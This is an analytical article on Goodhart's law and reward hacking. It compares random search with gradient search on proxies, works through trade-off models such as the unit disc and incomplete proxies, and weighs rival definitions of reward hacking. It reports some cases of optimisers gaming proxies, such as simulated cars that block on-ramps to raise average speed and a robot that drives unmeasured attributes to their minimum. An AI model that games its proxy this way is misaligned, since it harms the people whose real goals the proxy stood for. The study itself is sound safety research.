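The bit-string task doesn't support either side. From a random start, both local rules leave the target half as random as before, so the average target is 25 at any proxy score, as it is under sampling. The answer depends on how the target and the proxy's error vary from place to place, and in this task the two halves are independent.

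One reply to Garrabrant compared local search to water running downhill in the United States. Water from a random starting point is far more likely to reach the mouth of the Mississippi than Death Valley, although Death Valley is lower, because the river drains a huge area. Random sampling would land on equal-sized patches of the two places equally often. The writer guessed that working rockets are surrounded by almost-working ones that local search can follow towards them, whereas a design that manipulates its judges would stop working after small changes. If so, local search on human approval could be safer than random sampling.

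### The experiment by Hubinger and Schmidt-Nielsen

AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger and Peter Schmidt-Nielsen ran Garrabrant's comparison with small neural networks. The target was a network with ten inputs between 0 and 1, three hidden layers of ten neurons each, and a single output. They trained it on 1,023 random data points because untrained networks were so smooth and so alike that a proxy could learn them too easily. The proxy was a second network of the same design, trained to match the target's values at 50 random points.

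They then drew a million random points and recorded the proxy and target values of each. Starting from the same points, they took 50 gradient steps uphill on the proxy and recorded the values again. They sorted both sets into narrow bands of proxy value and compared the average target value within each band. They repeated the whole procedure ten times and averaged the results.

At equal proxy scores, points found by gradient search had fairly consistently lower target values than random points. When Hubinger and Schmidt-Nielsen trained the proxy to match the target's gradients at the sampled points instead of its values, gradient search found points with higher target values than random points with the same score.

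They checked whether the two sets within a band differed in average proxy score, which could distort the comparison. With the narrow bands they finally used, the differences were between 0 and 0.01, which they considered negligible. As a second check, they replaced gradient search with the best of 100 random points, and this matched plain sampling, as it must.

### Why slopes matter

John Maxwell, who also replied to Garrabrant, had an explanation that fits both results. If the proxy is U = V + W, where V is the target and W is the error, then the proxy's slope is the sum of their slopes. Gradient search therefore mostly follows whichever of the two is typically steeper. It does especially badly when the error has many narrow peaks on broad bases, because it climbs those peaks, while random sampling rarely lands on them.

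A one-dimensional example shows the size of the effect. Let the target be sin x and the error 0.1 sin 100x, with x random. The error is a tenth the size of the target but typically ten times steeper. Among random points with a proxy score of 0.5, the error averages almost zero, so the target averages about 0.50. Gradient search from a random point stops at the top of the nearest ripple, where the error is nearly 0.1. Searches that end at a proxy score of 0.5 therefore have a target of only about 0.40.

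With the same proxy and the same search, the comparison reverses if the ripple is the target and the large wave is the error. Random points with a score of 0.5 then have an average target value close to zero, while gradient search ends at the top of a ripple, where the target reaches its maximum of about 0.1.

Maxwell also pointed out that a steep error doesn't make gradient search useless. If the slopes of the target and the error are uncorrelated, the covariance between the proxy's slope and the target's slope equals the variance of the target's slope, which is positive. In small steps from random starts, the target therefore rises on average, and its share of the proxy's gain is

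(target's mean squared slope)/(target's mean squared slope + error's mean squared slope).

For random sampling with normal errors, the corresponding share is σV²/(σV² + σX²), which uses the variances of the values themselves. Early in the search, local steps are therefore less efficient than sampling when the error accounts for a larger share of the variance in slope than in value. In the first sine example, the target accounts for 99% of the variance in value and 1% of the variance in slope.

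Gradient search can therefore raise the target even if its points have lower target values than other points with the same proxy score. It may have improved each point's target value a little and its proxy score much more. Maxwell expected the gradient group to be better on average if the comparison used the few best points from each group instead of points with equal scores. His argument depends on the error being roughly constant in size and unrelated to the target, but he warned that a learned proxy probably has larger errors on inputs unlike its training data.

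That warning applies to this experiment. Fifty points are sparse in a ten-dimensional cube, so the proxy's error probably varies a good deal from place to place. Fifty gradient steps could also move a point outside the cube, and the description of the method mentions nothing to prevent this. The reversal has a possible confounder too, because each gradient consists of ten numbers, so the second proxy was trained on 500 numbers and the first on 50. This extra information, as well as more accurate slopes, may have contributed to the second proxy's success.

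The experiment also tested only one small design, and its random starting points had no special advantage to lose. David Manheim tried something similar with random polynomials and found no clear result. John Wentworth objected to the whole setting because he thought real proxies usually fail through trade-offs that random functions don't contain.

Later work on optimisation supports the practical lesson about gradients. When engineers can't evaluate the true function during a search, they fit a substitute to old data and use gradient steps to maximise it. *Black-Box Optimization From Small Offline Datasets via Meta Learning with Synthetic Tasks* (2026) builds on a method by Hoang and colleagues that fits the substitute to the true function's gradients, because a gradient search depends on gradients rather than the function's values.

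### Training accuracy as a proxy

Research on neural networks offers a version of Garrabrant's comparison in which the proxy is a network's accuracy on its training examples and the target is its accuracy on new ones. Many different settings of the weights give perfect training accuracy. The question is whether the settings that gradient descent finds do better on new examples than those that random sampling would find.

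In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) studied small image-recognition networks whose weights can take only two values. Random networks with perfect training accuracy are far too rare to find by drawing them one at a time, so they used a sampling method from statistical physics to estimate how many networks have each combination of training and test accuracy. They then compared the most common test accuracy among the networks with perfect training accuracy to the test accuracy that gradient-based training achieved.

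Gradient descent gave higher test accuracy than random sampling in all 18 combinations of network, dataset and training-set size. With 30 training images of handwritten digits, the simplest network reached 28.5% test accuracy under random sampling and 58.7% under gradient descent. With 600 images, the figures were 75.0% and 88.5%. The gap generally narrowed as the training set grew, which Pakman and colleagues attribute to the networks that fit the training data perfectly becoming more alike in test accuracy.

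This is the opposite of Hubinger and Schmidt-Nielsen's first result, and a theoretical result suggests that neither always holds. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues, 2025) studies matrix factorisation, a simplified model of a neural network. It proves that random guessing, which draws weights until some fit the training data, generalises better as the model gets deeper, but generalises worse as the model gets wider and is then inferior to gradient descent.

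## Proxy and target under a shared limit

John Wentworth objected that experiments with random functions contain no trade-offs. In practice, proxies and targets often compete for the same money, time or attention. A factory that spends an hour making more nails can't spend that hour making better ones, so a high score on quantity leaves less time to improve quality.

A simple example is a point drawn at random from the unit disc, where x² + y² ≤ 1, with x as the proxy and y as the target. The disc's edge is the shared limit, so y must be close to zero when x is close to 1.

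### Average value and attainable value

Suppose the proxy is x and the target is y. At any given x, y is uniform between −√(1 − x²) and √(1 − x²), so its mean is zero. Because this mean is the same at every x, the proxy and the target are uncorrelated, and random search on x leaves the expected target at zero for every n. They are not independent, however, because the range of y narrows as x rises from 0 to 1. The highest attainable y is 1 at x = 0, 0.44 at x = 0.9 and 0.14 at x = 0.99.

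| n | Winner's average x | Winner's average y | Standard deviation of y | Highest y attainable at the winner's x (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 0.73 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.63 |
| 100 | 0.94 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.32 |
| 1,000 | 0.987 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.15 |

*Random search on x in the unit disc.*

The disc's edge rules out low values of y as well as high ones, so the average y doesn't change. Someone who accepts the winner loses nothing on average and avoids the worst outcomes. But the winner leaves less room to improve y afterwards without lowering x. On average, y could be raised to 0.85 from a single random point, but only to 0.15 from the best of 1,000 draws.

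The shared limit also makes shortlisting less effective. Under independence, ten candidates shortlisted by the proxy are as good as ten random ones. In the disc, the best y among the ten points with the highest x, out of 1,000, averages about 0.24, compared with 0.73 among ten random points. A test that only checked whether selection had changed the average target would not detect this difference.

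The limit restricts random search less when many quantities share it. In a ball with 100 dimensions instead of two, the best of 1,000 draws has an x of only about 0.3, and any one of the other coordinates could still reach about 0.95. Random search rarely finds an x large enough to restrict the other coordinates much, though a stronger optimiser would.

### A target that includes the proxy

If the target is instead x + y, the proxy x measures one of its two terms, and its correlation with the target is 0.71. Since y still averages zero at every x, the expected target under random search equals the winner's average x. This average rises from 0 with one draw to 0.73 with ten and 0.987 with 1,000, and approaches 1 as the number of draws grows.

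This target is highest at x = y = 0.71, where it is 1.41. The proxy is highest at x = 1, y = 0, where the target is 1. Moving along the edge from the first point to the second therefore lowers the target by 0.41. The target falls slowly at first: raising x from 0.71 to 0.9 lowers it by only 0.08, while raising x from 0.99 to 1 lowers it by another 0.13.

Both searches approach the same point, which is good compared with a random draw but poor compared with the best point. Moving to the proxy's maximum would increase the target for the roughly 91% of random points in the disc where it is below 1, and decrease it for the other 9%.

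### Starting points that people have already improved

Wentworth argues in his 2019 post *Constructing Goodhart* that real systems tend to resemble that 9%. The disc comes from a comment on the post that used only the edge of a circle. Someone pointed out in reply that the interior matters too, because x can rise there without any loss of y. Without an interior, it would be unclear why anyone thought x was a good proxy.

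The post's example is the old story of Soviet nail factories that made huge numbers of tiny, useless nails because officials judged them by the number produced. Wentworth draws the factory as a causal diagram. *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions* defines such a diagram as a network without loops, whose nodes are random variables and whose arrows are causal relationships. Arrows run from inputs such as the number of machines and the shape of the mould to the number, size and strength of the nails, and from those three to the nails' economic value.

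Adding machines affects value only through the number of nails, so the nail count is a good guide to how many machines to buy. The mould affects both the number of nails and their size, so a manager who chooses moulds by nail count alone will pick a small one, regardless of its effect on size. The nail count would be a safe proxy for every decision if inputs affected value only through it, but here they also affect value through size and strength.

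Trade-offs of this kind don't guarantee a loss. If someone sets up the factory at random, the mould is as likely to be too big as too small. If it makes giant useless nails, a smaller mould produces more nails and brings them closer to a useful size. Wentworth therefore expects no Goodhart effect from a random start, at least at first.

A working factory is different because its managers have already made the easy improvements. If a change raises one performance indicator and harms none, everyone quickly agrees to it. Changes that help one indicator but harm another lead to arguments, such as between the sales and quality departments, and the compromise may be far from ideal. The factory therefore ends up at or near a Pareto-optimal point, where improving any indicator means making another worse.

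In the disc, with x and y as the indicators, the Pareto-optimal points form the quarter of the edge between (0, 1) and (1, 0). From any of them, raising x lowers y, but the target x + y may still rise for a while. From x = 0.2, for example, the target climbs from 1.18 to 1.41 before falling to 1 at x = 1. Similarly, a factory with a perfectionist culture might make too few nails, so pushing for more would help. But the target is at least 1 everywhere on this quarter of the edge, so a search that reaches the proxy's maximum never finishes above its start.

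Considering only improved systems is one kind of filtering that can make an uncorrelated proxy harmful. Although x and y are uncorrelated over the whole disc, their correlation is −0.92 over points spaced evenly along the Pareto-optimal arc, and the correlation between x and x + y falls from 0.71 to 0.20. Random search on x also becomes harmful if it draws its candidates from the arc. The expected value of x + y is 1.27 for one or two draws, 1.12 for ten and 1.02 for 100, while the expected value of y drops from 0.64 with one draw to 0.14 with ten.

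Wentworth goes slightly too far in saying that optimising one indicator from a Pareto optimum will harm all the others. With three or more indicators, it must harm at least one of the others, but not necessarily all of them. The argument also depends on knowing which indicators people have been improving. A commenter offered overfitting (low error on training data, high error on new data) as a simpler example from a near-optimal start, and was asked in reply what the start was Pareto-optimal with respect to.

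### Attributes left out of the proxy

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell prove a general result about proxies that ignore part of the target. Their model has a human who wants to improve the world and a robot that does the work.

- The state of the world is a list of attributes, and the target rises with every one of them.
- A cost function also rises with every attribute, and only states whose cost stays within a fixed limit are feasible. Each attribute has a lower bound.
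- The proxy rises with some of the attributes and ignores the rest.
- The robot moves through feasible states until the proxy reaches its highest possible value, or grows without limit if it has none.

If the state converges, every attribute that the proxy ignores ends at its lower bound. If one were still above its bound, the robot could lower it slightly, which would leave room under the shared limit to raise an attribute that the proxy counts. The proxy would then rise, so it could not have been at its maximum.

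The disc breaks the model's assumption that sacrificing an ignored attribute always frees up something, however low the attribute already is. The disc's cost, x² + y², falls as y drops towards zero but rises again once y is negative, so the search stops at y = 0 instead of continuing to −1.

Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives an example in which x is happiness, y is beauty, the target is x + y and the proxy is x. A state is feasible if 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. The target is highest, at 6.64, when x = y = 3.32. Maximising the proxy instead pushes y down to its lower bound, which Neth sets at 0, though other bounds give very different results.

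| Lower bound on y | Highest attainable x | Target at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| −1 | 4.29 | 3.29 |
| −5 | 4.32 | −0.68 |
| −10 | 4.32 | −5.68 |

*The result of maximising x when 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20.*

Lowering the bound from 0 to −10 lets the robot raise the proxy by 0.07, but doing so lowers the target by almost ten points. If the bound were minus a million, the robot would give up a million points of beauty for almost no gain in the proxy.

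The main theorem gives the condition under which this happens. It concerns the set of states that reach a given level of the target and satisfy the cost limit, whether or not they respect the lower bounds. If this set is compact (closed and bounded) for every level, then maximising any incomplete proxy brings the target below any chosen level, provided the lower bound of some ignored attribute is low enough. The converse also holds. Loosely, compactness means that a large enough change in any direction makes the state infeasible or undesirable. It tends to hold when each further unit of an attribute adds less value relative to its cost.

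The theorem holds whatever path the robot takes, but it assumes that the proxy reaches its limit. It therefore applies to random search only when n is very large and the base distribution includes the extreme states.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. The target is the sum of ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the sum of their squares may not exceed 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. In their simulation, the target rises at first, levels off and then falls below its starting value. It also eventually falls below that value when the proxy counts any other pair of attributes.

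This example is the disc in four dimensions. The best state gives each attribute a value of 5, for a total of 20. Maximising revenue plus engagement gives those two attributes 7.07 each and the other two 0, for a total of 14.1. According to the paper, the example meets the theorem's conditions, but a sum of squares rises with each attribute only while that attribute is positive. Very negative well-being would use up the limit just as very positive well-being does, so the target can never fall below −20. The example therefore shows a real but limited loss from a good start.

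### Objections to the model

Neth points out that the theorem doesn't predict a loss in any particular case, because the actual lower bounds may not be low enough. In the example with happiness and beauty, maximising the proxy lowers the target from 6 to 4.25 when the start is x = y = 3, but raises it from 4 to 4.25 when the start is x = y = 2. The compactness condition also excludes every target that is bounded below, although squeezing x + y into the range from 0 to 1 with an S-shaped curve wouldn't change the ranking of states, so the failure would be the same.

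Neth instead proposes a condition on the starting state, called Actual Balance. It holds when some attribute that the proxy ignores starts above its minimum, and every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the starting state. Maximising the proxy drives that attribute to its minimum, so the final state must be worse than the starting one. The condition holds for the start at x = y = 3 but not for the one at x = y = 2.

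Actual Balance fits the cases better than compactness does, but it nearly assumes the conclusion. The mathematics shows that the ignored attributes go to their minimum, and Actual Balance stipulates that this is worse than the present. Whether real situations satisfy the condition is an empirical question. Neth finds it plausible that they do because the world is already somewhat balanced. Wentworth gives a similar reason.

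In a forum post, vojtakovarik objects to both papers' assumption that the cost rises with every desirable attribute. He argues that this almost never holds and that the main results depend on it. For example, exhausted workers may produce less than rested ones, so an employer who maximised output would have a reason to let them sleep even if the proxy ignored their well-being. As in the disc, the neglected attribute would stop falling once further cuts no longer helped the proxy, though it could still end up well below what the workers would want.

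Including every attribute in the proxy doesn't remove the problem entirely. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) derives a condition under which unlimited optimisation of such a proxy can still drive the target to its lowest value. The loss is smaller on the disc, where maximising x + 0.1y gives a target of 1.09 and maximising x + 0.5y gives 1.34, compared with the best value of 1.41.

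### Remedies

One remedy in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* is to stop the robot from changing any attribute that the proxy ignores. If the proxy measures the target correctly with those attributes held fixed, every gain in the proxy is an equal gain in the target. In the disc, this means raising x until the point reaches the edge and then stopping. A search that starts at the best point stays there, and no search ends with a lower target value than it started with.

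Keeping y fixed gives a lower target than unrestricted optimisation of x when y starts out negative, as it does for half of all random starts. Averaged over random starts in the disc, raising x with y fixed gives a target of 0.85, whereas unrestricted optimisation always ends at 1. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge a further difficulty, which is that the robot has to avoid affecting a large and partly unknown set of attributes.

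Their other remedy is for the human to replace the proxy at regular intervals. This fails if the robot might destroy any amount of an ignored attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy, because the only safe choice is then to switch it off immediately. They therefore assume an efficient robot, which lowers an ignored attribute only when it needs the resources this frees. The human gives it a proxy made of the attributes that currently add the most value for the resources they use, and the target then increases if the robot takes small steps.

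In the disc, increasing x uses up the limit at a rate of 2x, so increasing the smaller coordinate adds more to the target for the same use of the limit. Starting on the edge at x = 0.3, the human would choose x as the proxy until the two coordinates were equal, which is the best point, and then switch the robot off. With more attributes, the paper combines the two remedies. The proxy includes only the attributes that add the most and the least to the target per unit of the limit used, the rest stay fixed, and the human keeps updating the choice. This process converges to the best feasible state if each further unit of an attribute adds less to the target and uses up more of the limit.

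Neth objects that the human would need to measure every attribute and know how much each one contributes to the target. People use proxies because they can't do this. A less demanding rule is to stop as soon as the target starts to fall, which requires knowing only whether things are getting better or worse. Even that can be hard to tell if the harm takes time to appear or has other possible causes.

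### The SatisfIA simulations

In the models so far, the proxy omits something or gives it the wrong weight. Simulations can show how large such errors have to be before random search gives worse results. *Aspiration-based, non-maximizing AI agent designs* (Heitzig, 2024) documents the SatisfIA project, which designs AI agents that aim for a chosen level of achievement instead of a maximum. Heitzig and Simon Dima built two toy models of misjudged preferences for this project.

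In the shopping model, an agent divides a household's budget among several goods. If good j is worth c_j to the household and receives a fraction f_j of the budget, the true utility is

Σ c_j ln f_j.

The best budget gives each good a share proportional to its true value. The agent uses the same formula with estimated values. If an estimate is close to zero, the agent spends almost nothing on that good, and the loss can be arbitrarily large because the logarithm has no lower limit.

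The simulation drew true values at random and multiplied each by a random error whose logarithm had a standard deviation of σ. It then ranked about 1,000 random budgets from lowest to highest estimated utility and averaged the true utility at each rank over many sets of values. At σ = 1, where a typical error is a factor of 2.7, average true utility rose all the way up the ranking, from about −50 at rank 200 to about −37 at the top. At σ = 3, where a typical error is a factor of 20, it rose until about rank 950 and then fell so sharply that the top-ranked budget was worse on average than one at the 95th percentile.

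A calculation with two goods, each with a true value of 1, supports this result. An even split of the budget has a utility of −1.39, and a random split averages −2. Choosing the split with the highest estimated utility averages −1.8 at σ = 1, better than random, but −3.7 at σ = 3, much worse than random. With errors that large, one good usually looks far more valuable than the other and gets nearly the whole budget.

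Heitzig and Dima found a stronger decline with fewer goods. They suggest that with many goods, most random budgets are mediocre and few come near the best budget by either measure. The 100-dimensional ball shows the same effect, because random search there rarely reaches the region where the shared limit lowers the target.

In the ranking model, the agent learns a person's preferences from examples. A state of the world consists of five quantities between −1 and 1, and its true utility is a random polynomial multiplied by a factor that shrinks to zero at the edges of the range. The person ranks 20 random states, with small errors, and the agent fits its own function to the ranking. The simulation compares the true and estimated rankings of 1,000 new states and repeats the procedure 100 times.

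The agent's top-ranked state was in the worst fifth in about a quarter of the runs. A random choice would be there 20% of the time, and the write-up concludes that optimising the estimate is worse than random in this respect. The 1,000 states in each run don't strengthen that comparison, because each run has only one top-ranked state. With 100 runs, the standard error is four percentage points, and chance alone would produce 25 or more such runs about 13% of the time. Reliably detecting a true difference of this size would take around 500 runs.

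The same simulation gives much stronger evidence of a benefit. The top-ranked state was among the truly best tenth in about 25% of the runs, compared with 10% for a random choice, a difference of five standard errors. It was in the better half about half the time, the same as a random choice.

These figures suggest that the estimate led to more very good states than chance would, and possibly more very bad ones. The polynomial has 1,024 coefficients, so a ranking of 20 states gives little information about most of them. But the true utility is close to zero near the edges, and if the agent's estimate has the same form, its highest scores will tend to lie further in, where true utilities are further from zero, both positive and negative. A high proxy score would then widen the spread of the target, whereas in the disc a high score narrows that spread.

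## Whether an uncorrelated proxy counts as a Goodhart failure

In the plain bit-string task, best-of-1,000 raises the proxy from 25 to about 36 and leaves the expected target at 25. Whether this counts as a case of Goodhart's law or of reward hacking depends on the definition, largely because published definitions differ on whether a proxy has to be any good to begin with.

### Collapse of a relationship

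The task is not a Goodhart effect as Manheim and Garrabrant define it, because the two halves of the string have no statistical relationship that could collapse. It also does not fit their opening description of the problem, in which a metric can improve a system but people use it so heavily that further optimisation is ineffective or harmful. Using the number of ones in the first half as a metric could never have improved the second half.

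*Embedded Agency* describes the regressional variant more loosely, as a less than perfect correlation between proxy and goal. Under this description, the bit-string task is an extreme case of regressional Goodhart, since its correlation is zero. Manheim and Garrabrant's model of the variant doesn't cover the task, because their proxy is the goal plus independent normal noise, which makes the correlation always positive.

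Their definition also makes the verdict depend on whether the proxy used to be related to the target. In one of their causal examples, a teacher changes students' grades, which raises the metric without adding to anyone's learning. Suppose the teacher replaces every grade with a random number. Grades are now independent of learning, and this is a Goodhart effect because an earlier relationship has collapsed. A college that then admits the applicants with the highest grades is doing random search on an independent proxy, as in the bit-string task. Someone who saw only the final grades and what each student had learned could not tell whether grades had ever been related to learning.

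### Hackable pairs

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare policies instead of relationships. In the bit-string task, a policy can be any distribution over strings. Write J_U(π) and J_V(π) for the expected proxy and target under policy π. The proxy and the target are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains some π and π′ with

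J_U(π) < J_U(π′) and J_V(π) > J_V(π′).

A proxy and target form a hackable pair if some change of policy raises the expected proxy and lowers the expected target. The bit-string task meets this condition, since a policy can move from a string with 25 ones in each half to one with 26 in the first half and 24 in the second. For two random strings, the proxy and the target give opposite rankings about 42% of the time and the same ranking equally often. In the remaining 15% or so, the strings tie on at least one count. Random search doesn't favour the harmful changes, because the string with the higher proxy is as likely to have the higher target as the lower one.

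Whether the proxy and target count as hackable can depend on the policy set. If the set contains only best-of-1, best-of-2, best-of-3 and so on, every policy has an expected target of 25. Switching between them therefore never lowers the expected target, and the pair is unhackable. Skalse and colleagues call a reward trivial on a set of policies if it is the same for all of them, and a trivial reward is unhackable with respect to any other reward.

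A constant proxy, which gives every string the same score, is unhackable on every set of policies. Random search on it amounts to picking a string at random, so the target has the same distribution as it does under random search on the first 50 bits. Oddly, the first-50-bits proxy is still hackable under the definition.

Unhackable pairs of rewards are rare. The paper's main theorem covers the set of all stationary policies, which choose an action using only the current state. On this set, two rewards that are unhackable and non-trivial must rank all policies identically. Unhackable pairs are still rare when the set includes only policies with nearly the best proxy score, or only nearly deterministic ones.

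The argument is simplest when policies can be mixed by tossing a coin, as in the bit-string task. If two rewards are unhackable, some policy is best under both and some policy is worst under both. Mixtures of these two policies form a scale from worst to best. Under each reward, any other policy π is equal in value to one point on this scale. If the two points differ, a mixture halfway between them is better than π under one reward and worse under the other, so the pair is hackable. The two points must therefore be the same for every policy, which means both rewards rank all policies the same way.

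If the set of policies is finite and at least two of them behave differently, every true reward forms an unhackable pair with some other reward that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. One can be found by changing the true reward gradually towards a reward that reverses the order of two policies. The two policies must tie before their order reverses, and a reward that ties them without reversing any other pair is unhackable with respect to the true reward.

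The paper illustrates this with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to its owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot can only choose which rooms to clean. If the robot may also toss a coin to decide between cleaning the attic and cleaning nothing, this second proxy becomes hackable, because the coin toss has a higher proxy value than cleaning the kitchen (0.5 against 0) but a lower true value (0.5 against 1).

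A definition this strict hardly distinguishes good proxies from useless ones. In the bit-string task, a proxy that scores 1 when the target half has at least 25 ones, and 0 otherwise, has a correlation of 0.80 with the target, but it is also hackable. Switching from a string with 24 ones in the target half to a coin toss between a string with none and a string with 25 raises the expected score from 0 to 0.5 but lowers the expected target from 24 to 12.5.

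Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict and that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". They suggest weighting each misranked pair by how likely an optimiser is to encounter it, or ignoring pairs whose true values differ only slightly. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that hackability doesn't show whether the optimised policy is beneficial or harmful.

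Wahi applies the same pair of inequalities to successive steps of an actual optimisation, and treats a rise in the proxy with a fall in independently measured performance as a signal of over-optimisation. Random search on the bit-string task doesn't produce this signal in expectation, but individual runs often do, because a new leader with a higher proxy score has a lower target score than the old leader 46% of the time. Wahi adds that the signal doesn't cover all reward hacking, because an exploit can also raise the proxy and leave task quality unchanged. On average, random search on the bit-string task also raises the proxy and leaves the target unchanged.

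### Correlation as an entry requirement

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan's *Correlated Proxies* starts from the problem that a definition of reward hacking based only on outcomes is too broad. Optimising the negative of the true reward would lower the true reward, but Laidlaw et al. would not call this reward hacking, because nobody would have considered the negative a reasonable proxy.

They therefore call a reward an r-correlated proxy if its correlation r with the true reward is positive over the states and actions that a base policy visits. Under their definition, reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy gets a lower true reward than the base policy. The proxy is hackable if this happens for at least one of its optimal policies.

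In their traffic simulation, the true reward falls as total commute time rises, and the proxy is average speed. The two are correlated under ordinary human driving. When the researchers trained a few autonomous cars to maximise average speed, the cars blocked the on-ramps, which let traffic already on the highway move freely. The true reward dropped from about −2,280 to −57,380. In the other four environments they tested, the proxy and the true reward were also positively correlated under the base policy, and unrestricted optimisation also left the true reward below the base policy's.

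The plain bit-string task fails the correlation requirement because r = 0, but it would otherwise count as a Goodhart failure. Every string with 50 ones in the first half is optimal for the proxy, and one of these has no ones in the second half, so at least one proxy-optimal policy does far worse on the target than a random draw.

A tiny change to the proxy reverses its classification. Adding 0.001 to the score when the first bit of the target half is a one makes the correlation positive, at about 0.00002. Some optimal strings still have only a single one in the target half, so the new proxy is hackable. Random search on it never lowers the expected target, and raises it very slightly because the added term breaks ties in favour of strings with that extra one.

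Requiring the proxy to be correlated with the target also excludes some real losses. Random search on U greatly lowers the target −U², but the definition doesn't count this as reward hacking because the correlation is zero. In the example with one disastrous candidate in 1,000, the correlation was zero when that candidate's target was −50 and 0.42 when it was −5. The definition therefore excludes the more severe of the two losses, even though a designer who tested that version on a small sample would probably have adopted the proxy in good faith.

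According to *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, this definition is less strict than the one by Skalse and colleagues. A proxy that is hackable under the newer definition is also hackable under the older one, unless the base policy already maximises the proxy. But a proxy can be hackable under the older definition and not under the newer one, as in the bit-string task.

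The correlation requirement does useful work in the paper's main theorem, which limits how far the target can fall. With gains measured in standard deviations under the base policy,

target gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²)·χ²)).

Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence, another measure of how far selection moves the distribution. It is the factor by which selection changes each outcome's probability, averaged over the outcomes that selection produces, minus one. For best-of-1,000 without ties it is about 499, which makes the bound almost useless. Under a bivariate normal distribution with r = 0.1, the bound allows the target to fall by as much as 190 standard deviations, but the target actually rises by 0.32.

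The bound is more informative when selection is gentle. Suppose a policy multiplies each candidate's probability by 1 + cz, where z is the candidate's proxy score in standard deviations from the mean and c is a small constant. The proxy then gains c, χ² is c², and the target gains exactly cr. For small r, the theorem guarantees about half of that gain. Both the gain and the guarantee shrink to zero as r does, even though the formula contains a factor of 1/r.

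*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same requirement by training a policy against a set of rewards that are sufficiently correlated with the true one. If the required correlation were zero, no policy could be guaranteed to beat the base policy, because for any change to the policy, some reward uncorrelated with the proxy would not increase.

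### Weak, strong and benign

Majka and El-Mhamdi classify outcomes by what happens among candidates whose proxy scores exceed a threshold, as the threshold rises.

| Outcome | Correlation above the threshold | Expected target above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | Stays positive | Approaches its maximum |
| Benign | Falls to zero | Approaches its maximum |
| Weak | No condition | Stays below some level short of the maximum |
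| Strong | No condition | Approaches its minimum |

*Majka and El-Mhamdi's classification.*

In the bit-string task, the expected target is 25 out of a possible 50 whatever threshold the proxy has to exceed, so this is weak Goodhart. The label is not very informative, because it means only that strong selection doesn't maximise the target. It also applies to the example with a small exponential error, where the expected target levels off at 0.99 out of 1. The literal condition for weak Goodhart also includes every case of strong Goodhart.

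The terms "weak" and "strong" come from El-Mhamdi and Hoang, who use them differently from Majka and El-Mhamdi. Their formal test is the correlation between proxy and target among the top scorers, which is near zero in the weak case and negative in the strong one. The bit-string task is weak by this test too, but other cases change category. When candidates are either good or bad and the proxy's error follows a power law, the correlation among the top scorers becomes negative, so El-Mhamdi and Hoang would call the case strong. Majka and El-Mhamdi would call it weak, because the expected target falls back only to its base mean, halfway between its minimum and maximum.

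Both classifications describe only the distribution of candidates above a threshold, so neither accounts for where a search starts. A local search that starts with 50 ones in the target half and ends with 25 has lost half its value, but neither classification measures that loss.

### Angles between rewards

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) give a geometric account in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. In reinforcement learning, an agent takes a series of actions and collects rewards. For each policy, one can list how often it takes each action in each state, giving later steps less weight. This list is a point in a high-dimensional space, and the points for all policies fill a convex shape with flat sides, whose corners are deterministic policies. A policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of its frequencies, so every reward function corresponds to a direction in which reward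 rises fastest. The angle between two rewards is the angle between their directions within the shape, and it is zero exactly when they rank all policies identically.

The path starts inside the shape and always moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. If the true reward is less than 90 degrees from the proxy, it rises too, until the path meets a wall. The path then slides along the wall, and the true reward may fall.

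Suppose that, in a plane, the proxy and the true reward each rise by 1 per unit of distance in their own directions, which are 50 degrees apart. Before the wall, each unit of movement in the proxy's direction adds 1 to the proxy and cos 50°, or 0.64, to the true reward. If the line perpendicular to the wall lies between the two directions, 30 degrees from the proxy's, each unit of sliding along the wall still adds 0.5 to the proxy but subtracts 0.34 from the true reward. If the true reward's direction were only 20 degrees from the proxy's, on the same side, sliding would add 0.17 to the true reward. Sliding lowers the true reward when the angle between the true reward and the proxy is larger than the angle between the perpendicular and the proxy.

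The researchers rescale each reward so that the worst policy gets 0 and the best gets 1. Zero optimisation pressure gives a uniformly random policy, and full pressure gives the best policy for the proxy. The Goodhart drop is the highest true reward at any pressure minus the true reward at full pressure. Their formula subtracts in the opposite order, which makes a drop negative, but they report drops as positive numbers.

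*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* tested grid worlds, a grid with a cliff, randomly generated environments and tree-shaped ones. In each environment, it drew two random reward functions, used one as the true reward, and made ten proxies by mixing the two in different proportions. True reward dropped in 19.3% of the experiments, which comprised 30,400 data points. This share depends heavily on how the paper drew the rewards and chose the mixtures, and it includes small drops as well as large ones. A commenter on a forum post with the same title objected that drawing reward functions uniformly at random is "an extremely dubious assumption". Two random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly always close to perpendicular, whereas designers choose proxies because they resemble the goal.

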